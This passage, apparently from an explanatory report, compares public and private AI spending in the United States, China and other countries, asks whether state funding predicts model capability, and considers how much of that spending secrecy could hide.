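| Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, South Africa | Various | – | No comparable figure | – | None known | – |

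### Concentration and capability

Total AI spending is concentrated in the United States and China, but public spending is less so. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports an estimate by a team affiliated with the think tank China Finance 40 Forum, which put public and private AI spending in 2026 at $840 billion in the United States and $220 billion in China. By that count China spends about a quarter as much as the United States, compared with an eighth when only the capital spending of big technology companies is counted. China's $220 billion includes $60 billion for training and running models.

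Japan and South Korea spend public money in the same range as the United States, at least on paper, whereas BRICS spending is concentrated in China. The programmes of the UAE, India, Brazil and Russia in the table spend about $2.3 billion a year domestically, compared with at least $8 billion from China's guidance funds alone. China's share is therefore more than three quarters even by the lowest estimate, and probably over 90% when its other programmes are included.

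Public spending is a poor predictor of who has the best models. American companies lead even though the US government pays for almost no frontier training. Japan and South Korea spend billions but are behind China. DeepSeek released V3, R1 and V4, the models it is best known for, before taking any outside money. Moonshot, which made the best open-weight model of late 2026, grew mainly on capital from private technology companies.

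The comparison does not show that public money is useless. A state with a large programme and weak models may have started the programme because its models were weak. A dozen countries are also too few for a statistical test. The state may also have paid for things that the laboratories now rely on, such as the engineers' education or the factories that make Huawei's chips. The Big Fund has been investing in the Chinese foundry SMIC for over a decade, and Rhodium Group reports that SMIC's rising output of AI chips helped Chinese companies to spend more in 2026. Investment in chips takes a long time to produce results, and China's is arguably only starting to produce them.

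DeepSeek offers something close to a before-and-after comparison of state funding. If its models gain on the American ones in 2027, the state's $4.4 billion will have been part of the reason, though it will be difficult to separate its effect from that of Tencent's money or new Huawei chips.

Private spending predicts AI capability better than government spending does, but only roughly. China's AI companies invest about a sixth as much as American ones yet remain only months behind, helped by distillation and rented chips.

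### How much secrecy could hide

China, like the United States, hides part of its AI spending. Local governments hand out many of the grants and tax breaks and do not share the details, as Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal* (2025) explains. Cheap loans from state-owned banks are even harder to see. If a company borrows 100 billion yuan at one percentage point below the market rate, it receives a subsidy of a billion yuan a year that appears in no AI budget. DeepSeek has no routine duty to disclose anything. Outsiders learned what its first investors had paid from a stock-exchange filing by a luggage maker that had put money into one of the funds.

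China could not be secretly matching total American investment, because it would have to hide more than $600 billion a year, over twice its official defence budget. It also does not have the chips to spend that money on.

The ranking of public spending is less certain. The security company Recorded Future judged in 2025 that Chinese government-led funding probably exceeded that of American federal and state governments combined. The table also shows China ahead, though not by much at the lowest estimate of its spending. If American intelligence agencies spent a tenth of their budget, or $11.5 billion a year, on AI, American public spending could exceed the lowest estimate for China, but not the highest.

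Claims about state-funded frontier training are the most vulnerable to secrecy, because one hidden programme could change the conclusion. The Pentagon, the Chinese military or MGX could be paying for a large model that appears in no budget, though the data centre would be hard to hide.
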